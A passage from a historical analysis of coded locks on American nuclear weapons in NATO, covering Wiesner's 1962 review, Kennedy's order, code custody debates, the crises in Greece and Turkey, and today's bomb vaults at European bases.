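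Stevens's own contribution was a concern about the manuals and training courses that Sandia supplied to the armed services, which described the weapons' electrical circuits in extreme detail. He thought this detail weakened protection against deliberate misuse because it taught many people more about the weapons than their jobs required.

### Wiesner's four objectives

Kennedy asked Wiesner to review the cost and engineering of the locks. Wiesner's memorandum of 29 May 1962, attached to The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), sets out four purposes that a lock might serve, in increasing order of technical difficulty:

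1. It could safeguard a weapon against an "individual psychotic".
2. It could meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. It could prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during high tension or actual combat.
4. It could ensure that a weapon was useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures had met the first objective, at least in part. The new equipment would give further and "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual, and would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons in a crisis or a battle. It could not fully achieve the fourth objective, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had yet developed a mechanism for that. Wiesner left the legal and political requirements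 out of his review.

His wording on the third objective was cautious, because deterring soldiers only makes them less likely to try, whereas the objective was to maintain control even if they did. How far the lock could do that depended on whether the soldiers already had the code, which was a matter of procedure rather than engineering.

### Five programmes and Kennedy's order

Wiesner gave Kennedy five options, each covering more weapons than the one before. The Atomic Energy Commission estimated the costs and completion dates.

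| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Installation complete | Total cost ($ million) | Spending in fiscal year 1963 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| II | All weapons for allied NATO forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
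| III | All weapons for allied NATO forces, including those British systems | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| IV | Option III, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those on American delivery systems in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| V | Option IV, plus the American systems in Britain and weapons for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

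Under the first option, the government would have spent $2.9 million to put locks on the Jupiters and on the bombs carried by allied alert aircraft. These were the weapons that allied crews could have launched soonest. Wiesner counted four armed aircraft per squadron, up from the two that Norstad had authorized in 1960.

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the fifth option in National Security Action Memorandum 160. He told the Defense Department to prepare an installation schedule and to consult the State Department about the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies. He also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks.

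More than half of the money, $13.2 million, was for weapons assigned to American forces. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the administration had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated", and that locks on weapons aboard American ships might cause delay for no benefit. The Joint Committee also wrote to Kennedy that it would be premature to install the devices on every system before anyone had experience operating them.

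Holifield blamed part of this on what he called the principle of uniformity, the argument by officials in the White House and the State and Defense Departments that the United States should treat nuclear forces in NATO alike. When they decided not to give thermonuclear bombs to allied alert squadrons, they also took the bombs away from American squadrons. Several members of the committee had objected in a letter to Kennedy on 14 May, and Lemnitzer agreed that uniformity had never been a main principle of NATO. Locking only the allies' weapons would have been cheaper, but it would also have shown the allies plainly whom the United States distrusted.

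Besides diplomacy, another argument for the wider programme was that American forces might also use a weapon without authority. The committee had always thought of the lock as protection against spies, saboteurs and rebellious colonels in allied countries, and a bomb on an American carrier did not need one for that purpose. Wiesner's third objective, however, mentioned "our own or allied" forces. An American captain who wrongly believed that war had begun could start one as easily as a Turkish or German captain could. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks, lists rogue or pressured American troops among the people they guard against, but names allies as the original motivation.

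### How the first locks worked

For bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles, the Atomic Energy Commission recommended an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. Two custodians connected a portable control box to the weapon by cable and entered a four-digit code. Under a rule called split knowledge, each knew only two of the digits. The older two-man rule had relied on one custodian to notice and stop the other's mistake or wrongdoing, but with a divided code, neither could unlock the weapon alone, even if the other was asleep.

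For bombs that could not easily take the new lock, the Commission proposed a stopgap, a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. It also proposed storing the plugs for these bombs, the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles and the 8-inch shell in safes that could destroy their contents. Custodians would still withhold a physical part, but it would be better protected. The programme left out the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon for troops near the front, because its very small size and possible forward position made it particularly difficult to equip.

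Sandia kept the lock separate from the parts that prevented accidents. Both were switches that interrupted the arming circuits, but they had to close at different times. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target. The lock's switch should close as soon as practicable after a proper order, so that the crew is ready. If one switch did both jobs, a crew that unlocked its weapon on the ground would also remove a protection against accidents in the air. This is also why different groups of engineers designed the two.

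The first kits reached the US Air Force units with custody of the missiles about seven months after the funding came through. Cotter and Smith carried the control equipment, about 25 pounds of boxes and batteries, onto airliners to demonstrate it in Washington. They later went to Europe to help officers work out how to manage the codes and release them on the president's authority. The batteries and chargers were unreliable, so two more Sandia engineers, Kenneth Flynn and Gene Ives, went out to work on them. Stevens writes that they also eased some of the "extreme resentment" among the military.

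In March 1963 the government gave the programme the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). The programme may not have followed Wiesner's plan in every respect. In July 1964, a month before the last installations were due, the deputy secretary of defense was still writing to the White House about modified installation on various weapons, as The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* records. Honest John and Nike Hercules warheads still had the stopgap mechanical combination locks more than a decade later.

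### Later generations and American strategic forces

Custodians had to operate the first electromechanical locks on the ground. Later versions let the crew enter the code through a controller in the cockpit, so an aircraft could take off with its bomb still locked. Holifield had argued that American control ended "after the wheels are up". The United States could keep some control over a locked bomb after takeoff, as long as the pilot did not already have the code.

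Another version accepted any of six six-digit codes, so commanders could unlock some weapons without revealing how to unlock them all. Later locks also shut a person out after a limited number of wrong codes. Some weapons also had a disabling feature, which Stevens describes as a way to delay an intruder by making one or more parts inoperable. Bellovin cites a weapons designer who thought that bypassing a lock should be about as complex as a very difficult surgical operation.

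Progress towards Wiesner's fourth objective was slow. Livermore began work on a highly tamper-resistant system, and the Atomic Energy Commission transferred the work to Sandia in 1963. The engineers had no performance standard to meet, because nobody had defined the threats or decided how a weapon should respond to them. They finished development by the mid-1960s, and Sandia shelved the technology until a customer wanted it.

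The United States was also slow to put locks on its long-range missiles at home. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on the Minuteman, the Air Force's main intercontinental missile, until officials had considered a feasibility report. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told Burr that the missiles had no locking codes until 1977. The Navy preferred that local commanders keep a removable part of many of its weapons, according to the National Security Archive, but this would have made submarine missiles too slow to fire.

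A lock on a warhead does not stop a crew from launching the missile. This became a concern with the Pershing II, a missile that the U.S. Army stationed in West Germany in the 1980s. Its computerized exercises ran the countdown to one second before take-off, and Stevens formally dissented from the Army's plan because he feared a deliberate unauthorized launch. Army Captain John Wagner, who had worked at Sandia, solved this with a safety device on the missile's first stage that needed its own coded signal. Without it, a crew might have fired a missile with a locked warhead at the Soviet Union, whose commanders could not have known that the warhead would not explode.

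### Who holds the code

Wiesner told Kennedy that the combinations could be "held at any echelon of command". The president's staff, SACEUR or a regional headquarters could keep them. If circumstances required, the American custodial officer at the site could have the combination, and the weapons would be as ready for use as they had been before the locks were added.

Wiesner intended this to reassure people who worried about readiness, but it also meant that giving the custodian the code would bring back most of the old weakness. The lock would still stop a pilot who flew off before anyone unlocked his bomb. But a custodian who decided that war had begun, as Kennedy feared the Americans at the Jupiter sites might, could unlock the weapon without an order. He would also have the code while stationed among allied soldiers who might want it. Splitting the code between two custodians helps,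 unless both give way or make the same mistake.

Kennedy's order did not specify who should hold the codes. An inspector who found a lock on every bomb would therefore have learned little about how hard the bombs were to use without permission. He would also have needed to know where the codes were, who could send them, and at what stage of an alert commanders planned to distribute them.

The timing matters because a code is harder to take back than an arming plug. After a crisis, the custodian can return the plug to its safe, but a code he has learned keeps working until someone resets the lock. A commander who expected his communications to fail would want to send out the codes early, during the period of tension in which Wiesner hoped the lock would prevent unauthorized use. Wiesner mentioned the possibility of using different codes for different weapons. This would limit how many weapons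 a single early release could unlock, but headquarters would have more codes to track and send correctly.

### If the code does not arrive

In September 1962, shortly before he left to become SACEUR, Lemnitzer explained the military's main objection to the locks to the Joint Committee. He accepted that they were useful where other nationals might get hold of American weapons. But he expected communications in a nuclear war to be "tenuous", and he did not want American forces to be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. He was concerned that a device the government had hurried into service could, in effect, disarm the United States.

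Wiesner had already been asked whether equipment installed so hastily would make the weapons less reliable. He reported general agreement that it would not, because the lock was simple. But he was speaking of the weapon itself, and the trouble with batteries in Europe suggests that the equipment for entering the code was a weaker point.

On communications, Wiesner argued that a headquarters able to send a "go code" could also send the lock's number, and that some such order was presumably necessary "if any control is to exist". The argument is strong for the allied units, which were never supposed to receive a usable weapon without a release order. If the order did not arrive, the custodian was meant to keep the weapon whether or not it had a lock. However, a custodian might understand a garbled order well enough to act on it, but still be unable to open the lock because a digit of the code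 was missing.

Lemnitzer was thinking of American forces, some of whose commanders did not expect to wait for an order. At the February 1961 briefing for Acheson, Stern said that a few enemy weapons could eliminate the top command in Washington, Omaha and Norfolk, so the order to attack might never go out. According to the US State Department's record, Stern had found that the military was not worried about this, because aircraft commanders, "as loyal Americans", would know that a war was on and attack. Locks would remove that fallback, because commanders could not use their weapons if an enemy destroyed the headquarters that held the codes.

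Stern considered the fallback a poor one. Commanders acting separately would miss many targets, and one of them might mistake an accident for an attack. A pilot on alert at Lincoln Air Force Base, only 40 miles from the bomber force's headquarters in Omaha, could have seen the mushroom cloud from an accidental explosion and concluded that war had begun. The United States was already addressing the problem another way, by keeping a general airborne over Omaha and preparing a Navy cruiser as a command post at sea. If several such posts held the codes, an enemy would have to destroy all of them to disarm the force, but each additional post would be another place from which someone could release the codes without authority.

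In Europe the dispute depended largely on whether communications would improve. Lemnitzer told the committee that the military was working hard on them and that new systems would be running by the end of 1962. His objection was therefore strongest when he made it. But nobody could test the network under nuclear attack, and a commander who doubted it would still have had reason to ask for the codes in advance.

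### Seizing a locked weapon

In July 1961, Pender objected that a lock could "not preclude seizure of, or unauthorized access to, the weapon". He therefore doubted that locks would settle the State Department's dispute with the Joint Committee over custody, since the Atomic Energy Act forbids foreign governments to possess a nuclear weapon, even one they cannot set off.

He conceded that the device would probably remove "the primary motive for seizure", since a colonel who wanted to attack a neighbour immediately would gain little from a bomb he could not arm. Other motives would remain, because the bomb would still contain nuclear material and design secrets, and a rebel group could bargain with it without detonating it. Wiesner thought the first locks were inadequate against a government with skilled engineers and plenty of time, which was a more serious threat than a few officers in a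 hurry.

The lock made the guards' job easier but did not replace them. Before, they had to keep an intruder away from the weapon altogether, because he might use it at once. With the weapon locked, they or reinforcements might have time to recover or destroy it.

Pender was right about the legal dispute. Holifield was still pressing it three months after Kennedy's order. He supported the locks because they gave the United States more control, but he did not treat control as a substitute for the possession the law required.

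### Codes from SACEUR, Washington and the host

At the Acheson briefing, Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, suggested giving the host country its own "go" code, so that authorizing an attack would require two codes. Acheson wondered what nationality a NATO general in an airborne command post should be. The others thought it would not matter, because a physical control on the warhead could require inputs from several sources. After Acheson left, Henry Owen of the State Department learned that it would be "perfectly feasible" to require signals from SACEUR, the United States and the host together. Wohlstetter thought allied countries might insist on a similar arrangement once they had considered the matter further.

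A host government could already refuse to let its pilots fly. A code would let it enforce that refusal if the pilots disobeyed. The code would therefore protect the government from its own officers as well as give it a veto over Washington. If those officers overthrew the government and captured its code, they would still need the other two codes.

SACEUR's code would have added less than it seemed to, because he was an American general under the president's orders and so less independent of Washington than the host was. His code would mainly have prevented someone in Washington from releasing a weapon without NATO's military commander. Requiring Washington's code would have prevented SACEUR from acting alone, which was the greater worry for anyone who shared Pender's fear that commanders would not wait for the president.

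Each additional code also makes it more likely that a properly authorized weapon will fail to unlock. Suppose each of the three offices has a one-in-ten chance of being unable to send its code in time, and the failures are independent. All three codes would then arrive about 73 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if the weapon needed only one. In a war the failures would often have a common cause, such as an attack on the communications network, so the real figures could be better or worse.

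A lock that accepted any two of the three codes would be more dependable, at about 97 percent on the same assumptions. But SACEUR and the host could then release an American weapon without the president, which would defeat the purpose of American control. Washington and SACEUR could also release it over the host's objection, leaving the host with only its old power to keep its pilots on the ground. To give both governments a firm veto, the lock had to require both of their codes every time, even though losing either one could leave the weapon locked in a war.

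## Custody during crises in Greece and Turkey

If someone seizes a nuclear weapon, its lock gives the guards more time to recover it, but they might still have to take it back from the host country's own army. American officials had to consider that possibility seriously several times in Greece and Turkey. Little of the record is public. The US government kept the presence of its nuclear weapons in Turkey secret for decades, and censors have blacked out long passages of the main official history of the 1974 crisis.

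### The Turkish coup of 1960

Army officers overthrew the Turkish government in May 1960, about a year after the first American bombs and Honest John warheads arrived in the country. Late that year, staff of the Joint Committee told State Department officials that Turkey had been so unstable that General Norstad had twice almost ordered all the weapons out. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, they feared that coup leaders might seize a poorly protected weapon and use it to threaten rival forces or the government.

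Norstad read the record of the meeting and denied this. By his account, the committee had asked about precautions during the coup, and his command had answered that officers had reviewed the routine evacuation plans to make sure they were up to date. He said he had not known about the review at the time.

Both sides had a stake in the story, since the committee's staff wanted tighter custody and Norstad was responsible for the existing arrangements. But Norstad's version is not very reassuring either, because if it is accurate, the commander who would have ordered an evacuation did not know that his officers were checking the plans for one.

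### Cyprus, July 1974

In July 1974 Greece and Turkey, NATO allies that both had American nuclear warheads stationed with their forces, came close to war. Greece's military junta organized a coup in Cyprus on 15 July. When Turkish troops landed on the island on 20 July, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger sent an order to the American command in Europe. The OSD Historical Office's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, part of the Pentagon's official history, describes the order, but censors have deleted what he wanted done. The remaining text mentions aircraft in Greece and Turkey, followed by the phrase "from surface-to-air missiles in Greece".

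Schlesinger was almost certainly ordering the removal of nuclear weapons from aircraft and missiles on alert. In a telephone call during the crisis, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger assured the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, that the nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured". This could mean that Americans had unloaded the weapons, moved them to storage or flown them out.

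At least some of the nuclear warheads in Greece probably stayed there after it withdrew its forces from NATO's command on 14 August 1974. A Pentagon memorandum of September 1975, summarized in the Department of Defense's history of custody, proposed removing all nuclear air-defence weapons from a country outside central Europe. The warheads there had already been taken off their missiles, which now carried conventional rounds, but they were still in storage and needed American custodians and guards. Censors deleted the country's name, but Greece fits because Schlesinger's order covered its surface-to-air missiles. If the country was Greece, the warheads had remained there for more than a year after the withdrawal.

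The released text does not record how long the work took. It mentions reports that the Turks were "not cooperating fully" with American efforts, apparently those to carry out Schlesinger's order. The custodians had to work on allied airfields to unload bombs from allied aircraft, so an uncooperative host could have delayed them without touching a weapon.

Schlesinger was worried partly because the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned that neither government was likely to survive a humiliation over Cyprus, and that an incident could start a full-scale war between them. American analysts had also predicted what would happen in such a war. Censors deleted the prediction, but it was probably reassuring, because the OSD Historical Office writes that Schlesinger acted "although" the analysts had made it. He did not want to rely on it because the junta had already proved unpredictable.

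Greece also took American military property in the same days, when it seized an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three of them meant for Turkey, and unloaded the cargo. The junta did this even though it depended on American support. Stealing a warhead would have been a far graver act, but fear of offending Washington had not stopped the junta from taking the munitions.

A custodian in Greece could not have been sure who would command the soldiers outside his fence. When the junta mobilized the army on 20 July, officers not loyal to it took command of combat units. On 22 July officers of one army corps demanded a new government, and by early on 24 July a civilian prime minister had replaced the junta.

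The United States had no ground combat troops stationed in Greece or Turkey. Poole, in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, writes that 1,800 Marines were at sea near Cyprus. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that a company in Europe could begin moving towards the island in 12 hours and that a battalion would need 60. Help from Europe would probably have taken about as long to reach a storage site in Greece or Turkey. Only the host's army could have arrived within the few hours that the Pentagon's 1968 directive allowed.

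The most important barrier was therefore the distance between warhead and delivery system. Once a bomb was back in storage, an allied crew would have had to get past the guards, find it and load it before taking off. Schlesinger could restore this separation by ordering his own forces to return the bombs to storage, as long as the host countries let the custodians move them.

He may have wanted to go further. On 21 July he and Kissinger argued over a proposal that censors have deleted almost entirely. They left only the remarks that the Soviet leaders would have to be told and would regard it as "quite a plum". Those remarks would fit a proposal to withdraw all the nuclear weapons. That afternoon Washington gave Athens and Ankara twelve hours to accept a cease-fire and threatened a consequence that censors have also deleted. Both governments accepted. If the threat was to remove the weapons,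 Washington was trying to keep the weapons safe and also using them to put pressure on its allies.

### Turkish soldiers in "these areas", 1975

Congress cut off military aid to Turkey in February 1975 because the Turks had used American equipment in Cyprus. In July, after the House refused to ease the embargo, Turkey shut down American operations at most of its bases. Incirlik, an air base in the south, stayed open for NATO purposes.

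On 9 August Schlesinger and Brown discussed the nuclear weapons in Turkey with President Ford. A development that is still classified had made them anxious. Brown said that during the takeover of the American facilities "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", by which he presumably meant the storage sites. He thought the Turks had behaved very responsibly so far.

Schlesinger wanted to avoid a "nasty incident", so he suggested telling the Turkish government there had been some mistake and then removing the weapons. The pretext might have spared both governments embarrassment, but Turkey would still have had to let the weapons travel on its roads and through its airspace.

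Brown was more concerned about the guards. If the American officer in charge of a site could not communicate with the outside, he had discretion to start shooting. Brown wanted the officer to hold fire unless he faced "an obvious raid". Under the existing instructions, two lost soldiers and a dead telephone line could have led to a gunfight between allies. Brown's rule would have made that less likely, but it would also have given more time to an intruder who pretended to be lost.

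### Incirlik, July 2016

By 2016 Incirlik was the only place in Turkey where the United States was still believed to keep nuclear bombs. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016), a paper for Congress, puts their number at about 50, based on unofficial reports. About 2,700 Americans were at the base, according to Inside Defense, far more than at the custodial sites of the 1960s. But the base was Turkish, and a Turkish general, Bekir Ercan Van, commanded it.

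On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Colonel David Trucksa, who commanded an American air group at Incirlik, learned of the coup attempt when a subordinate told him to turn on the television. He recalls in *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016) that the power went out while some of his aircraft were in the air and he was wondering what to do if the base came under attack. In Washington, a Pentagon official complained that their usual contacts were not answering the phone.

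On Saturday the Turkish government closed its airspace to military aircraft. It sealed the base for several hours and let no flights leave, according to WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017). American flights resumed on Sunday, the day news broke that Van and 11 other Turkish service members from the base had been arrested. On Monday General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told reporters that the chain of command at Incirlik was working again, as Business Insider's *50 H-bombs are 'waiting to be used or misused'* reports. The base ran on generators until commercial power returned on Friday 22 July. An American spokesman called the effect on operations "exceedingly minimal" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*.

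The government had taken these measures against the plotters. Mark Fitzpatrick, an arms control specialist quoted by the Belfer Center, says Van had used the base's resources to refuel the F-16s that bombed the Turkish parliament. If so, the commander of the Turkish forces around the American bombs helped the rebels on the night of the coup.

There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs. Fighter Sweep reports that a spokesman for the American command in Europe told reporters that all its assets in Turkey were under control and that there had been "no attempt to challenge that status", but he did not mention nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's press secretary, Peter Cook, would not say whether keeping the bombs in Turkey was a good idea.

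This silence left room for rumours. At the end of July a social media post claimed that Turkey had "surrounded" a NATO nuclear base. Truthdig's *Turks Briefly Block Access to U.S. Air Base and Nuclear Bombs* cites a Turkish news agency's report of a more limited event, a four-hour blockade. Woolf records that Turkish citizens protested outside the base that month and called for its closure. None of these accounts shows that anyone approached a storage vault.

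To get a usable bomb, the rebels would have had to get past the guards, the vaults and the coded locks. The distance to suitable aircraft would probably have been another obstacle. Andreasen, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Building a Safe, Secure, and Credible NATO Nuclear Posture*, list Turkey's nuclear-capable F-16s at Balikesir, hundreds of kilometres to the west, and note that Turkey's part in the nuclear mission is unclear. But the rebels tested none of these barriers, because they wanted to take over the country in one night and already had aircraft with conventional bombs.

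The Americans could not have flown the weapons out that Saturday without defying the Turkish government, which had closed the airspace and so grounded the custodians' aircraft along with the rebels'. The government was the loyal side and had no apparent quarrel over the bombs. A host that wanted them could have kept the airspace closed for longer and blocked the supply of fuel for the generators.

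### Why the weapons are hard to withdraw

The coup attempt revived an old argument over whether the bombs should stay at Incirlik. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, was among those who questioned keeping them there. Others argued that the bombs were secure because a thief would be extremely unlikely to succeed while American and NATO forces used all necessary means, including deadly force, to recover the weapon.

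This argument is persuasive if the threat is a small group of rebels. It is weaker if the threat is the host government, which could surround the site with an army, so that using deadly force would mean choosing to fight a NATO ally.

In their foreword to the 2018 report, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn favour bringing home all the American bombs in Europe. They argue that this would reduce the risks from terrorism and political instability with little loss of military capability, because the bombs would be so hard to use in a war. They add that NATO has been slow to consider a withdrawal because the allies avoid steps that might suggest disunity to Russia.

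The timing of a withdrawal is also difficult. A 1972 Pentagon paper about an Asian host, whose name censors have deleted, predicted that the host would adapt if it had 12 to 18 months' notice but would be badly shaken by removal on short notice. The paper also warned that advance notice could increase the danger of action to prevent the removal. A trusted host could safely be given the long notice, but removing weapons from a host that might seize them would require secrecy and speed, which would cause a diplomatic crisis.

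The Pentagon tried to reduce this problem by keeping fewer bombs in that country, so that the custodians could remove them all more easily or disable them more quickly in an emergency. The defense secretary also ordered that every weapon there have a coded lock by the end of 1972. The paper described an attempted seizure as a remote possibility, but the Pentagon prepared for one while relations were still good.

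Even without a crisis, withdrawal could be slow. In August 1973 the Joint Chiefs asked to move some anti-submarine warheads from a site that was vulnerable to intruders and dissidents, and Schlesinger approved the move five weeks later. In another unnamed country, the United States could have brought weapons home but kept them there because they might serve as bargaining chips in negotiations over its rights. In March 1977 the State Department held up a withdrawal of bombs until it was clearer whether Congress would approve a defence cooperation agreement with the host. Washington had such agreements pending with both Greece and Turkey, so the host was probably one of them.

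These delays were diplomatically reasonable, but they meant that unneeded weapons would still be in place if relations suddenly worsened. The September 1975 memorandum had described some storage sites, again unnamed, that many in Congress believed an enemy could overrun or plotters could seize in a coup. It also described the military value of the weapons there as doubtful.

In October 2019, when the United States and Turkey fell out over Syria, the National Security Archive wrote that the security of 50 American weapons at Incirlik was still an unresolved question. Erdogan had recently complained that other countries had nuclear weapons and Turkey did not, saying "This I cannot accept". He was protesting against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and there is no sign that he meant to take the American bombs. But concern about the weapons, which in 2016 had been about rebellious officers, now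 extended to the government that had defeated them.

### What the absence of a seizure proves

No host is known to have seized an American nuclear weapon, even during the Turkish coup of 1960, the Greek coups of 1967 and 1973, the Cyprus crisis, the base closures of 1975 or the coup attempt of 2016. Supporters of custody can fairly say that it worked, particularly in July 1974, when Schlesinger was able to act before either host had moved against the weapons.

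No host country is known to have made a determined attempt to seize the weapons. When the Turkish government was closing American bases in 1975 to punish Congress, it left the nuclear weapons alone. The rebels in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt had other targets. The custody arrangements may have deterred attempts, or nobody may have wanted the weapons, and outside observers cannot tell which.

Six crises are also too few to show that the risk was small. If each had carried an independent one-in-ten chance of a seizure, the chance of all six passing without one would still have been about 53 percent. The record is consistent with a risk close to zero, but also with one that no American president would knowingly have accepted.

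## American bombs at European air bases today

The bombs at Incirlik belong to a stockpile of about 100 that the United States still keeps at six air bases in five European countries. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) puts the stockpile's peak at more than 7,000 weapons in 1971. The United States withdrew its ground-launched and naval weapons from Europe in the early 1990s, which ended the work of the custodians at missile and artillery sites. It has since removed most of the bombs too. Only bombs for aircraft remain, and armed aircraft had made Holifield's subcommittee doubt whether American custody was lawful.

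### Vaults in the shelter floor

All the bombs are now B61-12s, which have a guided tail kit and a yield of up to 50 kilotons, about three times that of the Hiroshima bomb. NATO confirms only that they are at "certain locations" in Europe. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many are at each base from satellite images, official documents and other sources.

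| Base | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would carry them |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s, with F-35As expected from 2027 |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As, since June 2024 |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados, with F-35As expected from 2027 |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados, with F-35As to follow |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American F-16s |
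| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American aircraft flown in for the purpose |

If these estimates are right, pilots from the host country would carry only about half of the bombs. At Aviano, Americans guard the bombs and fly the aircraft, so Italy provides the airfield but no part of the weapon system. Turkey and Greece also have F-16s with a reserve nuclear role, although Greece no longer stores bombs.

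The bombs sit in vaults under the floors of protective aircraft shelters, and an elevator brings them up. Each vault can hold four bombs but probably holds one or two. Kleine Brogel, Volkel and Büchel each have eleven shelters with vaults, enough for 44 bombs per base. Because the bombs are spread among the shelters, an intruder who opened one vault would reach only a few of them. A crew can also load an aircraft inside its shelter, without driving a bomb across the airfield in view of an enemy or a protester.

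This layout puts a bomb within a few metres of an aircraft that could carry it. The original plan for Thor would have kept the warheads in a central store, many hours from being ready. The separation at a modern base therefore depends much more on the vault, the guards and the bomb's coded lock than on distance.

At bases where allied pilots would deliver the bombs, an American munitions support squadron, such as the 701st at Kleine Brogel or the 704th at Ghedi, has custody of them. The squadron secures and maintains the bombs, and would hand them over to the host's air force if ordered to. The Americans also keep the means of unlocking them. Kristensen and colleagues say the most modern locks need a code of 6 or 12 digits.

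The custodians are better equipped than the ones Holifield met in 1960. NATO has added double fences and modernized the alarms and vaults, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judge in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that the security upgrades at all six active bases are complete. Four of the bases also have new loading pads for the C-17A, the only transport aircraft that the US Air Force allows to move nuclear weapons. Holifield's subcommittee had wanted the custodians to have their own evacuation vehicles, and the pads partly meet that request. But a C-17A still needs a working runway and permission to fly. Builders were reconstructing the entire runway at Büchel from September 2022, so for a time the Americans there probably could not have flown the bombs out.

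A seventh base may already hold bombs. In July 2025 the US Air Force made two unusual flights to RAF Lakenheath, an American-operated base in eastern England that had stored nuclear weapons until about 2007. The Federation of American Scientists noted heightened security at the time but doubted that the flights had delivered weapons, because it expected to see a finished security perimeter first. Alberque, in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, is confident that they did, and argues that the United States moved the bombs almost openly so that others would notice.

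The missing fence is a good reason for caution, but the Air Force could have used temporary guards instead. Kristensen and colleagues expect about 20 bombs at Lakenheath once the work is finished, which would bring the total in Europe to roughly 120. American aircraft would carry them, so they would not create a new dual-key arrangement.

### From the vault to a mission

In peacetime the US Air Force controls the bombs. NATO states in a February 2022 factsheet that a nuclear mission could go ahead only with explicit political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group and authorization from the American president and the British prime minister. The group consists of the defence ministers of every NATO country except France, which has never joined.

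After that, the order would go to the munitions support squadron. The squadron would bring a bomb up from the vault, unlock it or pass on the code, and give custody of it to the host country's air force. The exact sequence is secret, and the crew could load the bomb before or after the final order. An allied pilot would then fly the mission in an aircraft certified for that bomb, supported by conventional aircraft from other NATO countries.

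Kristensen and colleagues cannot see why the British prime minister would need to authorize the release of American bombs. NATO may have been describing nuclear missions in general, including any by Britain's own submarines. Taken literally, NATO's wording would give Britain a veto over the use of an American bomb carried by a Belgian aircraft, and it is hard to believe that any American president has agreed to that.

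The Nuclear Planning Group's approval also has less force than NATO's wording suggests. In guidelines agreed at Athens in 1962, the United States promised to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons if time permitted, and the allies accepted that there might be very little time. Later procedures gave special weight to the views of the countries that supplied the warheads, the aircraft or the territory, but the United States has consistently refused to give anyone a veto over its weapons.

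Kristensen and colleagues doubt that all the allies could agree on nuclear use unless someone had already attacked a member with nuclear weapons. They also quote Des Ball, an Australian specialist in nuclear command, who said in 1989 that it was difficult to imagine a decision-making system less able to work in time than NATO's. If NATO waited for 31 defence ministers to agree, it might never fly a nuclear mission.

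The United States and the host country each control something the mission needs, but the ministers of the Nuclear Planning Group collectively do not. If the American president and the Belgian government agreed to go ahead without the group's approval, it could only object. The requirement for its approval is a rule that no physical lock enforces, and the same is true of the British prime minister's authorization.

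### What longer notice changed

NATO no longer keeps allied aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons in peacetime, as it did under Norstad's alert of 1960. After the Cold War it extended the time allowed for getting the aircraft ready from minutes to weeks, and later to months. It may have shortened that time since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the bombs are still in their vaults.

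During the construction work at Büchel, Germany's nuclear-capable Tornados operated from two other airfields, Nörvenich and Spangdahlem, while the estimated 10 to 15 bombs apparently stayed at Büchel. NATO could not have allowed this under the old alert, when it needed two loaded aircraft per squadron at all times. At Incirlik, the bombs are permanently separated from the aircraft that would carry them, because Turkey does not let the United States base its fighter-bombers there.

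The longer notice probably strengthened custody more than any improvement to the locks or fences, because custodians with days or weeks to prepare can keep the whole weapon in a vault. A pilot who wanted to act without permission would need help to open the vault, raise the bomb and load it, all in front of an American squadron, and the bomb would still be locked.

NATO could stop keeping the aircraft armed because it does not depend on these bombs to answer a surprise attack. It describes the strategic forces of its nuclear members, particularly those of the United States, as the supreme guarantee of its security. The bombs in Europe would be very vulnerable in such an attack, since the locations of the six bases are public and an enemy could strike them all before any aircraft was loaded. A commander with no other way to retaliate would want the aircraft armed again.

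The separation could also disappear quickly in a crisis. If NATO loaded its aircraft before the president released the weapons, the custodians would again stand beside armed aircraft with allied pilots, much as they did in 1960. But the bombs would now stay locked until someone sent the code to the base.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 raised a question much like the one Congress had asked about section 92. Article I bars states with nuclear weapons from transferring them, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. Article II, which binds Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, bars states without nuclear weapons from receiving them or control over them.

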